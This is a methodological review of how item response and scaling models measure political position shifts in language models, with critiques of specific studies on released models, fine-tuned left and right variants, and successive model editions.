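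Even on this scale, changing the questionnaire between measurements is risky. Ibrahim and colleagues found that two survey programmes could place the same country's population up to 0.7 standard deviations apart, while successive waves of a programme that repeated its questions differed by only 0.05 to 0.11. A study that used one programme's items before training and another's afterwards might report a large shift in a model that had not changed. The discriminations are also less consistent across regions for some dimensions than for others. When Ibrahim and colleagues estimated them separately in five world regions, the median correlation between regions was 0.91 for anti-elite sentiment but only 0.28 for social liberalism.

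Most fine-tuning studies have too few models to estimate their own item parameters. In *Psychometric Alignment*, He-Yueya, Ma and colleagues (2024) needed at least 150 pupils to get stable parameters for a 50-question mathematics test, even with the Rasch model, which has only one parameter per item. Similar respondents make the problem worse, because an item's discrimination is hard to estimate when everyone has nearly the same position. Barmettler's 66 models, for example, varied less along the main dimension than four of the six Swiss parties did internally.

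### A few dozen models among thousands of people

A researcher can compare language models with people by fitting one item response model to both groups at once, a method political scientists call joint scaling. Bafumi and Herron used it to put American voters, members of Congress and the president on a single scale. The method assumes that the shared items have the same parameters in every group.

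Lewis and Tausanovitch tested this assumption on Bafumi and Herron's data and on earlier data from the political scientist Stephen Jessee, who had asked survey respondents how they would vote on 27 Senate measures. They fitted a model to each data set twice, first forcing the shared items to have the same parameters for legislators and the public, then letting the parameters differ. The table gives the percentage of answers to the shared items that each version predicted correctly.

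| | Same parameters | Different parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Jessee's data: legislators | 81.4 | 88.3 |
| Jessee's data: public | 75.9 | 76.0 |
| Bafumi and Herron's data: legislators | 82.3 | 88.4 |
| Bafumi and Herron's data: public | 81.9 | 82.0 |

Forcing the parameters to be the same for both groups barely affects predictions for the public but makes those for legislators six or seven points worse. Lewis and Tausanovitch explain that survey respondents greatly outnumber legislators, so the estimated parameters mainly fit the public. Overall accuracy in Jessee's data falls only from 83.3% to 83.1%, which hides the problem. But the constraint reduces fit on the shared items about as much as moving every legislator half a standard deviation relative to the public. Lewis and Tausanovitch conclude that these data support few claims about how close legislators are to voters.

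Jessee (2016), in *(How) Can We Estimate the Ideology of Citizens and Political Elites*, also warns that standard joint scaling can give misleading results. Shiraito, Lo and Olivella (2023), in *A Nonparametric Bayesian Model for Detecting Differential Item Functioning*, describe the check he proposed. The researcher estimates item parameters separately for legislators and voters, then scores each group with the other group's parameters. If the resulting positions are close to those from joint scaling, the two groups can share a scale.

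Shiraito and colleagues wanted to know which voters are comparable with legislators, so their model sorts respondents into clusters that share item parameters. In data on 32,800 survey respondents and 550 members of Congress, 73% of the voters shared the legislators' parameters. The other 27% answered the same questions, but their positions were not comparable with the legislators'.

Suppose a study scales 40 language models together with 4,000 people, and every model and person answers every item. The models supply about 1% of the answers. If an item's cutting point is 0 for people and 1 for models, the joint estimate will be roughly 0.01, so the study in effect scores the models with human parameters.

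Some of the resulting error cancels in a before-and-after comparison. If every cutting point is one unit higher for models than for people, human parameters place a model one unit too far to the left both before and after training, so the estimated shift is still correct. Errors in discrimination don't cancel, so if the items discriminate half as sharply among models as among people, the estimated shift will be about half its true size. Errors also don't cancel if training changes how the items work. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, argue that parameters validated on people need not hold for language models at all.

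Jessee's check would require separate item parameters for the models, and 40 models are too few to estimate them well. Even with larger groups, two sets of parameters can correlate highly when some items work differently in each group. He-Yueya and colleagues simulated two groups of 200 respondents answering 50 items. The estimated difficulties correlated at 0.95 when every item worked the same way in both groups, and at 0.87 when five did not.

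### The smallest shift a questionnaire can detect

In the two-parameter model, each item contributes a²P(1−P) to the statistical information about θ. The standard error of the estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total information. P(1−P) is largest when P = 0.5, so items measure θ best near their cutting points.

Take 20 items with a = 1.5 and cutting points at the model's position:

information = 20 × 1.5² × 0.25 = 11.25

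standard error = 1/√11.25 = 0.30.

An estimated shift is the difference between two such readings. If their errors are independent, its standard error is √2 × 0.30 = 0.42. A true shift must be about 2.8 standard errors to have an 80% chance of being detected at the usual 5% significance level. This is the sum of 1.96 to reach the significance threshold and 0.84 so that 80% of estimates pass it. The minimum detectable shift is therefore 2.8 × 0.42, or about 1.2 units. If one unit is a human standard deviation, this is the distance from the median person to about the 88th percentile.

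If the cutting points are two units from the model's position, P is 0.05 or 0.95, the standard error of each reading rises to 0.70, and the minimum detectable shift rises to 2.8. The next table applies the same formula to longer questionnaires.

| Number of items | Cutting points at the model's position | One unit away | Two units away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| 60 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.6 |
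| 120 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.1 |

These figures are approximate because the formula assumes that the information stays constant as the model moves. With 20 centred items, comparing the expected numbers of yes answers directly gives a minimum detectable shift of about 1.4, because a model becomes harder to measure as it moves away from the cutting points. A model that starts two units to the left of the items answers no to about 19 of the 20. A move to the right will soon change its answers, but a move further left can change at most one or two, so the questionnaire could not detect even a very large shift in that direction. A pilot run on the untrained model would reveal this problem before any money is spent on training.

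### Asking the same questions both times

Using the same questionnaire items, rather than different ones, before and after training reduces the error in the estimated shift, because models have quirks on particular items. A model may interpret one statement oddly, or may have seen another in its training data along with a popular answer. Any quirk that survives training affects both scores and cancels when the researcher subtracts one from the other. Errors in the item parameters largely cancel for the same reason.

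If the errors in the two readings have a correlation of r, the standard error of the shift falls from 0.42 to 0.42 × √(1 − r). The minimum detectable shift for the 20 centred items falls from 1.2 to 0.8 when r = 0.5, and to 0.6 when r = 0.75. The two-parameter model treats all answers as independent once θ is known, which implies that r is zero, so standard software will not report this gain. The researcher has to analyse the paired answers directly.

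Suppose a model gives 7 right-wing answers out of 20 before training and 13 afterwards. Comparing only the totals gives a p-value of about 0.06, just short of significance. If each item's answers before and after training are paired, the result depends on which answers changed. If six answers switched to the right and none to the left, a sign test gives a p-value of 0.03. If ten switched to the right and four to the left, the totals are the same but the p-value is 0.18. The test assumes that the switches are independent, so six switches on closely related items would be weaker evidence than six on different subjects.

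Pairing only helps if the rest of the procedure stays the same, including the prompt, language, order of the options and temperature.

### Repeated answers and repeated training runs

Researchers can increase their sample by collecting more answers, adding more items, training more copies or trying more base models. Which of these they need depends on the claim they want to make.

| Claim | What the study must repeat |
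|---|---|
| This copy now answers these questions differently | Sampled answers |
| This copy's position has moved | Items |
| This training method moves this base model | Training runs with different seeds |
| This training method moves language models in general | Base models |

Asking one model the same 20 questions 50 times produces 1,000 answers. Software that treats each run as a separate respondent would report a standard error of about 0.04 for the model's position, which is far too small. Because the runs are all draws from one model's response distribution, repeating them gives a precise estimate of how often the model agrees with these 20 sentences but no information about how it would answer others. Suppose the model's cutting points differ from the published ones by amounts that vary from item to item, with a standard deviation of one unit. Averaging over 20 items leaves an error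 of about 1/√20, or 0.22, however many times the researcher repeats the questions. In a joint scaling, entering the 50 runs separately would also give one model as much influence on the item parameters as 50 people.

Different models are not fully independent respondents either. *The Model as One Rater Among Several* (2026) warns against treating a panel of models as a panel of independent experts, because models often share political tendencies. Forty models may therefore provide much less evidence than forty unrelated respondents.

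Many researchers set the temperature to zero to make their results reproducible, but repeated answers then add almost no information. For this reason, *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) uses a positive temperature and gives each model the 62 Political Compass items four times in each of three languages.

A temperature of zero also removes the inconsistency in answers that an item response model uses to estimate distance. A language model with a 54% probability of answering yes should be placed close to the cutting point, but at temperature zero it answers yes every time. Suppose a language model at θ = 0.1 answers 20 items with a = 1.5 and b = 0. Its probability of answering yes is 0.54, so it answers yes to all 20. If training moves it to θ = −0.1, the probability falls to 0.46 and it answers no to all 20. This shift of 0.2 changes every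 answer, whereas a shift from 0.1 to 3 would change none. Items with a range of cutting points reduce the problem, but the answers still lack the errors that Poole and Rosenthal needed to estimate distances between senators.

Temperatures other than 1 change the scale. For one-word answers, a temperature T divides the log-odds of a yes by T, which has the same effect as replacing a with a/T. At T = 0.5, a model 0.4 units from the items' common cutting point will appear to be 0.8 units away. Keeping the temperature constant only partly solves this, because training that makes a model more confident has the same effect as lowering the temperature. The distortion may be small when answer probabilities are already close to 0 or 1, which would fit the tests in which Kamal and colleagues found no temperature effect.

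Even a perfect measurement of one fine-tuned copy is weak evidence about the training method, because a run with another random seed may shift the model by a different amount. Suppose three copies trained with different seeds shift by 0.9, 0.2 and 0.4 units, and the researcher has measured each shift almost exactly. The average is 0.5, but with only three runs the 95% confidence interval is −0.4 to 1.4. Ten runs with the same average and spread would narrow the interval to about 0.2 to 0.8, whereas sampling more answers from the original three copies would leave it unchanged.

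All these shifts are measured from the same reading of the model before fine-tuning. An error in that reading affects every copy's shift equally and does not average out over seeds, so this model needs the most careful measurement. To attribute the shift to the content of the training data, the researcher also needs comparison copies trained on neutral material, again with several seeds. A company that only wants to know whether one release has shifted does not need extra training runs, because its claim is about that copy alone.

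## Released models placed on the scales of legislators, judges and voters

Companies rarely disclose how they trained the models they release, so outside researchers can usually test only the finished model. They can compare its answers with those of people whose politics they know, or with those of the previous version. Aldahoul and colleagues compared 43 released models with members of Congress, Supreme Court justices and ordinary voters.

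### One set of models on three scales

The released models were scaled together with legislators, judges and voters, one group at a time. The survey questions come from the Cooperative Election Study, a large national survey of American voters.

| | Congress | Supreme Court | Voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 1,221 votes | 1,749 cases | 46 policy questions |
| People | 1,327 legislators | 16 justices | 60,000 respondents |
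| Models | 42 | 40 | 41 |
| Role in the prompt | House member | Justice | Voter |
| Method | W-NOMINATE, two dimensions | Bayesian item response model, one dimension | First principal component |
| Where the models fall | Mostly between the parties on the first dimension | All to the left of John Roberts and Anthony Kennedy | All on the Democratic side |

The first congressional dimension separates Democrats from Republicans almost completely, and the models are spread across nearly the whole gap between the parties. Aldahoul and colleagues interpret the second dimension as civil rights and social justice, and report that most models are more liberal on it than the median Democrat. This result deserves little weight until they clarify which end is liberal. They describe the positive end as conservative, but they place most models above the Republicans and call those models liberal.

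"Measuring Value Shifts in Fine-Tuned Language Models with Ideology Scaling" sets the direction of its Supreme Court scale by placing Antonin Scalia on the conservative side and Ruth Bader Ginsburg on the liberal side. No model was as conservative as Roberts or Kennedy, who are moderate conservatives on this scale, and the most liberal models were to the left of Ketanji Brown Jackson. The published chart leaves out the eight models that answered "Neither" in more than half of the cases.

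On the voter scale, strong Republicans average about +4.2 and strong Democrats about −3. All 41 models have negative scores. GPT-4o, from OpenAI, and GLM 5 Turbo, from the Chinese company Z.ai, are well to the left of the average strong Democrat. The most conservative models, including Anthropic's Claude 4.6 Sonnet, are only slightly to the right of the average weak Democrat.

The same models look fairly moderate compared with legislators but very liberal compared with voters. It is hard to say why, because the three comparisons use different items, roles, reference groups and methods.

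### Why the scales disagree

Part of the contrast comes from the choice of reference group. Almost no legislators fall in the wide gap between the parties in Congress, whereas many voters have views in the middle. Suppose the typical Democratic legislator is at −1, the typical Republican legislator at 1, and the average voter at 0. A model at −0.5 would then be both between the parties in Congress and to the left of the average voter.

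The order of the models changes from one scale to another, which a different reference group can't explain by itself, because it would only move the zero point or stretch the scale. GLM 5 Turbo is among the most conservative models on the first congressional dimension and among the most liberal on the voter scale. The reverse is true of Microsoft's Phi 3.5 MoE. Some of this may be measurement error, especially for GLM 5 Turbo. When Aldahoul and colleagues reworded the voter prompt, they could compare GLM 5 Turbo's answers on only 19% of the questions, because most of the rest were refusals or other unusable replies.

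The items are a more promising explanation. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on three online political questionnaires, ten times each, with the same kind of prompt and the same settings. Repeated runs gave similar scores, and differences between models accounted for about 90% or more of the variation on most axes. But the economic axes of two questionnaires, the Political Compass and SapplyValues, correlated at only 0.55. The Political Compass's libertarian–authoritarian axis had almost no correlation (0.05) with SapplyValues' measure of attitudes to state authority, but a much stronger one (−0.64) with its separate axis for cultural progressivism. Nearly all the models were in the same quadrant, which lowers correlations, and each questionnaire has its own scoring formula. Even so, changing the questionnaire changed how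 the models compared with one another, without any change of role or human reference group.

Bills and court cases also differ from survey questions in that their text rarely makes it obvious which answer is liberal. Aldahoul and colleagues suggest that this is why models' votes scatter. They measured the scatter by coding each vote +1 if it matched most Republicans and −1 if it matched most Democrats, then taking the variance. A model that always sided with one party would have a variance of 0, and one that split its votes evenly would have a variance of 1. The median model's variance was 0.99 on court cases and 0.66 on bills.

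The paper describes both figures as an essentially even split, but that fits only the court cases. If a share p of the votes match the Republicans, the variance is 4p(1−p), so a variance of 0.66 means the model sided with one party about 79% of the time. The median legislator's variance is 0.19, which corresponds to voting with their own party about 95% of the time, although legislators' votes are coded slightly differently. A left-leaning model that sometimes misjudged a bill's direction would produce a record like this, and W-NOMINATE would place it between the parties.

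Agreement bias could have a similar effect. Control of the House changed hands three times between 2007 and 2026, and the majority party largely decides which bills reach a vote. A model that voted yea on nearly everything would side with Democrats in some years and Republicans in others, so its estimated position would fall between the two parties. Distinguishing this bias from moderate views would require knowing the model's yea rate under each majority.

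There is less evidence about the effect of the assigned roles. Aldahoul and colleagues found mostly the same answers when they dropped the role instructions, but they tested this only on the survey questions. Real House members have a party and a district, but the prompt doesn't assign the model either. A direct test would ask each model to judge the bills as a voter and answer the survey questions as a House member. If the role mattered most, a model's position would change with the role rather than with the items.

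### When models outnumber the judges

The estimation method matters most on the court scale. Aldahoul and colleagues used the same votes to count how often each model agreed with the justices appointed by each party. Most models agreed with both groups at similar rates, which makes them look moderate, but the item response model placed some of them to the left of the most liberal justice.

Unanimous decisions explain part of the difference. They raise a language model's agreement with both groups equally, which moves a simple count of agreements closer to an even split. A unanimous case would provide no information about the justices' positions in an item response model fitted to them alone. But the case is no longer unanimous once the language models are added to the data. If all nine justices chose Side A and half of the 40 language models chose Side B, the disagreement among the language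 models would almost entirely determine the estimates for that item.

This problem affects the whole court scale, because the models supply more than four-fifths of the votes. For 305 of the 1,749 cases, Aldahoul and colleagues had no matching record of individual votes, so the scale includes no votes from the justices. The voter scale includes 41 models and 60,000 people, so the human answers set the item parameters. In Congress, if every member voted, 42 models would make up about 9% of the votes on a House bill and 30% on a Senate bill.

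A scale fitted mainly to models may measure whatever differs most among them, which need not be politics. Small models such as Llama 3.2 1B and Calme 3.3 3B are at the liberal end of both the congressional and the court scale. Newer and mostly larger models, such as GLM 5 Turbo and Qwen 3.5 35B, are at the other end of the models' range on both. This pattern could arise if the scales partly measured how well a model understands legal text or how much it remembers about the real outcomes. Answers to simple survey questions would depend less on either ability, which might be why the order changes on the voter scale. A useful check would be to scale only the cases that divided the justices, with item parameters estimated from the justices alone.

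A model's position can depend heavily on these choices. An earlier version of the study, which covered 31 models and 59 Supreme Court cases and used NOMINATE for the court scale, placed Llama 3.2 1B as the most conservative model, slightly to the right of Brett Kavanaugh. The current version places it among the most liberal, to the left of Jackson. The model's released weights are fixed, so the reversal almost certainly comes from the change in cases, prompts or method.

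Random answering doesn't explain the reversal either. When Aldahoul and colleagues shuffled the answer options in the earlier version, the model's answers to the court cases barely changed (kappa of 0.96), but its answers to the bills agreed no better than chance (kappa of −0.10). The model still has a position on the congressional scale because the software estimates one for any respondent with enough votes.

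A before-and-after study could have the same problem. If fine-tuning improved a small model's understanding of legal text, the model might move to the right on a scale like the court one even if its political answers elsewhere didn't change. Human item parameters would reduce this risk, but a control question about the subject of each case would detect it more directly.

### Precision and consistency

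Respondents with strong but mixed views can also get a moderate score, so Aldahoul and colleagues measured how inconsistent each respondent was. One of their measures is 1/SE, where SE is the standard error of the respondent's position in a two-parameter item response model of the 46 survey questions. A higher value is supposed to mean a less consistent respondent. Strong partisans score about 4.5, weak partisans 5.4 and the median voter 5.6.

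But 1/SE measures precision. Ignoring the prior, it is the square root of the statistical information, so it depends on the item parameters and θ, but not on which answers produced that θ.

Take four items with a = 1.5 and the cutting points below, where yes is the conservative answer.

| Cutting point | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondent 1 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Respondent 2 | no | no | yes | yes |

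Respondent 1 accepts the two mildest conservative proposals and rejects the two strongest, as a moderate would be expected to. Respondent 2 rejects the two mildest and accepts the two strongest. Both said yes twice, so both have an estimated θ of 0, a standard error of 0.85 and a 1/SE of 1.17. Under the item response model, the first set of answers is about 400 times as probable as the second, but 1/SE does not reflect this difference. To detect improbable answers like Respondent 2's, psychometricians use person-fit statistics, which compare the probability of a respondent's answers with what is usual for someone at the same position.

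Aldahoul and colleagues note that the survey gives the most information about respondents in the middle, where most of the cutting points are. This explains the low scores of strong partisans without assuming that their answers are inconsistent. The same applies to the models, so a low 1/SE may mean only that a model is far to the left.

Their other measure, the variance of answers coded +1 for conservative and −1 for liberal, has a related weakness. It again equals 4p(1−p), where p is now the share of conservative answers. The median voter's variance of 0.79 corresponds to giving 27% or 73% conservative answers. The models average 0.60 and strong partisans 0.61, which both correspond to about 18% or 82%. Since all the models lean left on this survey, calling them as consistent as strong partisans adds little to the finding that they give mostly liberal answers.

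Either measure could mislead researchers studying fine-tuning. If training moved a model from the centre to the far left, both would usually show a gain in consistency, even if the model's new answers fitted the left–right scale worse than its old ones.

### Tracking successive editions

Comparing versions of the same product avoids some of these problems, because a researcher can keep the questions, role and scoring the same. *"Turning right"?* (2025) applied the Political Compass Test more than 3,000 times to several versions of ChatGPT. Newer versions stayed in the libertarian-left quadrant but moved significantly to the right within it. *POW* (2025) compared models from many providers and found that later models from most providers were further left and more liberal by default than earlier ones, and would also express a wider range of political positions. The two studies cover different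 models, so both could be right, but neither supports a general claim that new models are moving in one direction.

An apparent trend can also depend on which model versions are compared. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) measured how consistently models respond to pairs of requests with opposite political slants. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 40.8%, GPT-5 64.7%, GPT-5.2 43.0% and GPT-5.5 57.2%. Comparing GPT-4 with GPT-5 would show a large improvement, but comparing it with GPT-5.2 would show almost none.

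Chance alone will also probably produce some difference between two editions. If a model gives the liberal answer to half of 200 questions, two independent tests of the same model will differ by about 4 percentage points on average. In *The Moving Target*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore compared the changes they observed with those expected if the models had not changed. They tested three generations each of four open model lines, Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma, on five benchmarks of trustworthiness, with three prompt templates for each. The average change between neighbouring generations was well above the expected level. Their benchmarks don't measure ideology, but the same comparison would work for political scores.

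Other tracking studies give less information about their precision. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) reviews several, including one by Naser (2026) that traced changes in moral values across released editions of 14 models. According to Kaplan, none of them reports how small a change it could reliably detect. Chen, Zaharia and Zou came closest in their comparison of the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They also reported how often a version gave a different answer when asked the same question again, and the figures were 2.8% and 7.0%. Without a figure of this kind, a reader can't tell whether a small difference in moral values between two editions is larger than ordinary variation.

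Newer editions also tend to be more capable, and a gain in capability can look like a change in values. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) reports that the value profiles of OpenAI's models became more compact and coherent from GPT-2, released in 2019, to GPT-5. GPT-2 was a base model and much worse at following questions, so part of this trend may come from newer models answering questions better. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) found that, for every major provider, larger and more capable models were further from the average moral judgements of American adults. Capability, later training or both could explain this, and the study had few questions and only one human sample.

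### What a difference between releases can show

A model's name doesn't always identify one set of weights. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) found sudden, lasting changes in models' answers on 3 September, 24 September and 2 October 2024. The October change appeared only in GPT-4o and coincided with OpenAI replacing the May version with the August version. The study found no clear cause for the September changes. Researchers who repeat the same questions frequently can therefore date a change to within a day or so, and a public record of updates may then suggest an explanation.

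Changes between releases are also hard to explain once the older model is retired. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) compared two releases of xAI's Grok on the same conversations about abortion. Grok 3 adapted strongly to the user. On a scale where 0 is the most anti-abortion position, its answers averaged 9.2 for strongly liberal users and 1.9 for moderately conservative ones. Grok 4.3 differed in which users it answered and in the positions it expressed. The study concludes that Grok's behaviour changed but that the data can't show why. Grok 3 is no longer available, so researchers can't test explanations by asking it new questions.

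Records of old conversations are only a partial substitute. Aldahoul and colleagues had other models classify the political slant of replies that ChatGPT had given to real users. The share of liberal replies exceeded the share of conservative ones by 8.6 percentage points for the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 and by 2.1 points for GPT-4. The researchers suggest that the update to GPT-4 made OpenAI's main product more neutral. But the two models had replied to different users, so the difference may come partly from the questions people asked.

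Even when two editions of a model are asked identical questions, the new one may differ from the old in size, pretraining text, preference data and the hidden instructions that the company adds to every conversation. It may not have been trained from the old edition's weights. If it wasn't, the two scores don't measure one model before and after further training, so their difference can't show what fine-tuning did to a particular model. A clear difference on fixed questions can still contradict a company's statement that an update left political answers unchanged, and it shows users that the new product will answer those questions differently.

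Researchers can attribute a change to training only if they control the training or have access to the model during it. Bhatia and colleagues controlled the training, so they could measure a model's stances at successive points and see at which stage the stances changed.

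## Experiments that train a model toward a chosen political position

A researcher who trains a model toward a chosen political position knows which way its score should move, so the experiment also tests the scale. If a questionnaire can't distinguish a model trained on conservative answers from one trained on liberal answers, it is no use for detecting accidental changes. In a simple version of this test, Rozado's RightWingGPT moved to the right on four published quizzes. Wachter and colleagues ran a more elaborate version with item response models.

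### Left and right versions of two models

Wachter and colleagues used very little training data to make left-wing and right-wing versions of both GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model from Meta. Each training example paired a question with an answer of one or two sentences, based on one of the twelve topics in a psychological scale of American social and economic conservatism. The left-wing Llama trained on 16 examples and the right-wing Llama on 33.

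For the test, Wachter and colleagues wrote 105 statements on subjects such as taxation, abortion, guns and immigration, and had eight experts and peers review them. They asked the four tuned models and the two originals how far they agreed with each statement, and went through the whole list 105 times with each model. The models replied in their own words, and another model, Mistral Small, sorted each reply into one of four levels of agreement or "prefer not to answer". It judged only agreement, not ideology, which limits the effect of any political leaning of its own. The researchers concede that this coding still needs validation.

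The originals often declined to take a side, and the tuned versions rarely did.

| Share of replies coded "prefer not to answer" | Original | Left-wing version | Right-wing version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 92.55% | 0.42% | 1.66% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 55.02% | 3.54% | 12.56% |

Wachter and colleagues fitted one item response model to the refusals and another to the direction of the remaining answers. The refusal model is the two-parameter logistic model, with θ as the tendency to refuse:

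P(refusal) = exp(a(θ − b)) / (1 + exp(a(θ − b))).

The preprint by Wachter and colleagues has a minus sign in the denominator where there should be a plus, and so does the version they published in July 2025. With the minus sign, the "probability" is 9.5 when a(θ − b) is −0.1, and it is negative whenever θ is above b.

For direction, they used Muraki's generalized partial credit model, which compares each answer option only with its neighbour:

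P(next option, given this option or the next) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − bⱼ))).

Both versions of the paper instead condition on this option or any higher one. That describes a sequential model, in which a respondent moves up the options one at a time and stops at some point. For an item with a = 1.5 and steps at −1, 0 and 1, a respondent at θ = −1 chooses the lowest option 44.8% of the time under the partial credit model and 50% under the sequential one. Wachter and colleagues fitted their models with the R package mirt, which has its own code for these formulas, so the misprints probably did not affect their estimates.

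In both families, the direction scores fell in the expected order, with the original model between the left-wing and right-wing versions. The paper shows the scores only as histograms, so readers can't calculate the size of either shift. Wachter and colleagues conclude that the original models are less ideological than earlier studies suggested.

### Why the separation is weak evidence

The experiment can't show how much of the separation came from training, because the tuned models also received political instructions during the test. The left-wing versions had a system prompt, a standing instruction given before the user's question, that told them to follow liberal principles such as social justice and equality. The right-wing versions had a conservative equivalent, and the original models had a neutral prompt. In the appendix to the published version, Wachter and colleagues write that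 the system prompt accounts for most of the ideological effect. It may also explain much of the fall in refusals, since a model instructed to express progressive values has less reason to decline. Separating the two influences would have required testing the original models with the political prompts and the tuned models with the neutral one.

The calibration is also circular, because Wachter and colleagues estimated the item parameters from the same six models they then placed on the scale. An item response model gives the most weight to items on which respondents differ consistently, and four of these six respondents had training and prompts designed to make them differ. The procedure would separate any two groups of models that disagreed on enough of the statements, whatever the disagreement was about. The 630 sets of answers don't solve this problem, because they are repeated runs of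 the same six models. Wachter and colleagues cite a rule of thumb of five respondents per item, or 525 for this questionnaire, but meet it only by counting every run as a respondent.

The refusal estimates suggest clusters of models rather than a continuous scale. The axis on the published chart of refusal discriminations runs to 30. At a = 30, the probability of refusing rises from 1% to 99% within about 0.3 units of θ. Discriminations this high usually mean that nearly all respondents in one group give one answer and nearly all in another give the other. Such an item can separate the groups but provides almost no information about differences within them.

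A better test, possible with the existing data, would estimate the item parameters from the three GPT models alone and use them to score the three Llama models. If the left-wing and right-wing Llama models still received clearly different scores, the parameters would have worked on models that weren't used to estimate them. This would still test only a narrow kind of transfer, because the training examples and the test statements draw on the same psychological scale.

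The original models' middle position is even weaker evidence. GPT-3.5 refused 92.55% of the time, which leaves about eight answers per run out of 105. A maximum-likelihood estimate from eight answers is very imprecise, and the prior would pull a Bayesian one close to the centre. The midpoint of the scale also has no political meaning of its own. If the left-wing version were more extreme than the right-wing one, a model halfway between them would lean left. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that their tool measures bias only relative to the tuned models.

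The study illustrates one advantage of item response models over fixed scoring. Before fitting the direction model, Wachter and colleagues reversed the coding of the statements they considered left-leaning. They included a statement that people with higher incomes should have more comfortable access to state-funded healthcare, which is not really a left-wing view, and left out one that the government should ensure similar economic opportunities for everyone. A simple sum would count answers to both statements in the wrong direction. An item response model can correct the mistake by giving such an item a negative discrimination, provided that the other items establish the direction well enough.

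Training in both directions is the most useful part of the design because comparing the left-wing version with the right-wing one cancels any effect they share, such as a greater willingness to answer. A comparison of either version with the original model would still include that effect.

### Five positions instead of two

A scale that separates left from right may still miss smaller differences. In *Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models*, Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2025) trained models toward five positions: progressive-left, left-wing, centre, right-wing and conservative-right. They started with public statements by 447 American politicians, whom they grouped into five clusters by the bills each had co-sponsored. GPT-4o rewrote the statements as first-person opinions and supplied a question for each, producing about 21,800 question-answer pairs.

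They used these to train three fairly small open models, Phi-2, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, in two stages. The first stage moved a model broadly to the left, centre or right, using the questions, passages from party manifestos with phrases missing, and exercises in classifying bills. The second stage trained it toward one of the five positions, using more questions and exercises in ranking five statements by how well they fitted that position.

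Their design separates the effects of training and prompting better than the previous one. They tested untuned models told to take a named position, tuned models without that instruction, and tuned models with it. They did not test untuned models without the instruction, so they have no neutral baseline for calculating a before-and-after shift.

Models trained toward distant political positions were clearly separated on political quizzes, but those trained toward neighbouring positions were much less clearly separated. The Political Coordinates Test resembles the Political Compass, but its axes run from −100 to 100.

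| Gap between positions | Quiz | Prompt only | Training only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive-left and centre | Political Compass | 2.44 | 7.38 |
| Progressive-left and conservative-right | Political Coordinates | 4.2 | 28.5 |
| Progressive-left and left-wing | Political Compass, economic axis | 0.74 | 1.03 |
| Right-wing and conservative-right | Political Compass, economic axis | 0.44 | 1.88 |

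After training, the gaps in the first two rows were highly significant, but the gaps between neighbours were not (p = 0.52 on the left and 0.17 on the right). Two possible reasons are that the training produced nearly identical models or that the quiz was too coarse to separate models that differed. Telling these explanations apart would require testing the same models with a more sensitive measure. The published version by Paschalides and colleagues, retitled *Adopting Beliefs or Superficial Mimicry?*, describes the same pattern as a difficulty in capturing subtle ideological distinctions.

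In their most demanding test, Paschalides and colleagues asked the models whether they would co-sponsor each of 1,000 bills. They added the answers to the legislators' co-sponsorship records and calculated a score from 0 (progressive) to 1 (conservative). The scores put the five positions in the correct order for all three models in all three conditions. These are the scores for Mistral.

| | Progressive-left | Left-wing | Centre | Right-wing | Conservative-right |
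|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| Training only | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Training and prompt | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.79 | 0.88 |

On the bills, prompting alone spread the positions over 0.76 of the scale, and training alone over 0.56. Training had the larger effect on the quizzes, so the paper's general conclusion that training works and prompts add little depends on the task. One reason for the difference may be that the bill prompts included the sponsor's party. A model prompted to act as a progressive can sign Democratic bills and reject Republican ones based on the party label alone.

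Paschalides and colleagues also compared the models with real legislators, but they report inconsistent averages for the legislators. The appendix gives 0.25 for left-wing legislators, while the z-scores in the main results imply about 0.31. Mistral's prompted version is closer to the real legislators than its trained version if the average is 0.25, but farther from them if it is 0.31. The order of the five positions is a more reliable finding because it does not depend on these averages.

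### Scaling the options instead of the respondents

An item response model gives each respondent a position. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, instead used a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, which gives each option a position for a single respondent. They show a language model two outcomes, such as receiving a kayak and a 10% fall in global poverty, and ask which it prefers. The utility of each outcome x follows a normal distribution with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x), and the probability of preferring x to y is

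P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means are 1 and 0 and both standard deviations are 1, the language model prefers x 76% of the time. Halving both standard deviations raises this to 92%. A computer program adjusts the means and variances until the predicted percentages match the observed choices as closely as possible.

The Thurstonian model uses the same idea of random utility that Clinton and colleagues applied to votes, but it doesn't assume that utility falls with distance on a left–right line. It can therefore represent preferences that don't fit on such a line, though it produces a list of utilities rather than a single ideological score. As in an item response model, the origin and unit are arbitrary, so a researcher has to put the utilities from before and after training on a common scale before comparing them.

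Pairwise comparisons require many queries because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of options. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) applied the method to 144 scenarios, which form 10,296 pairs. Asking about each pair ten times took 102,960 queries. Mazeika and colleagues had 500 outcomes in their main experiments, which form 124,750 pairs, so they asked about only some of the pairs. Their program repeatedly picked pairs with similar estimated utilities and few earlier comparisons, since these were likely to be the most informative.

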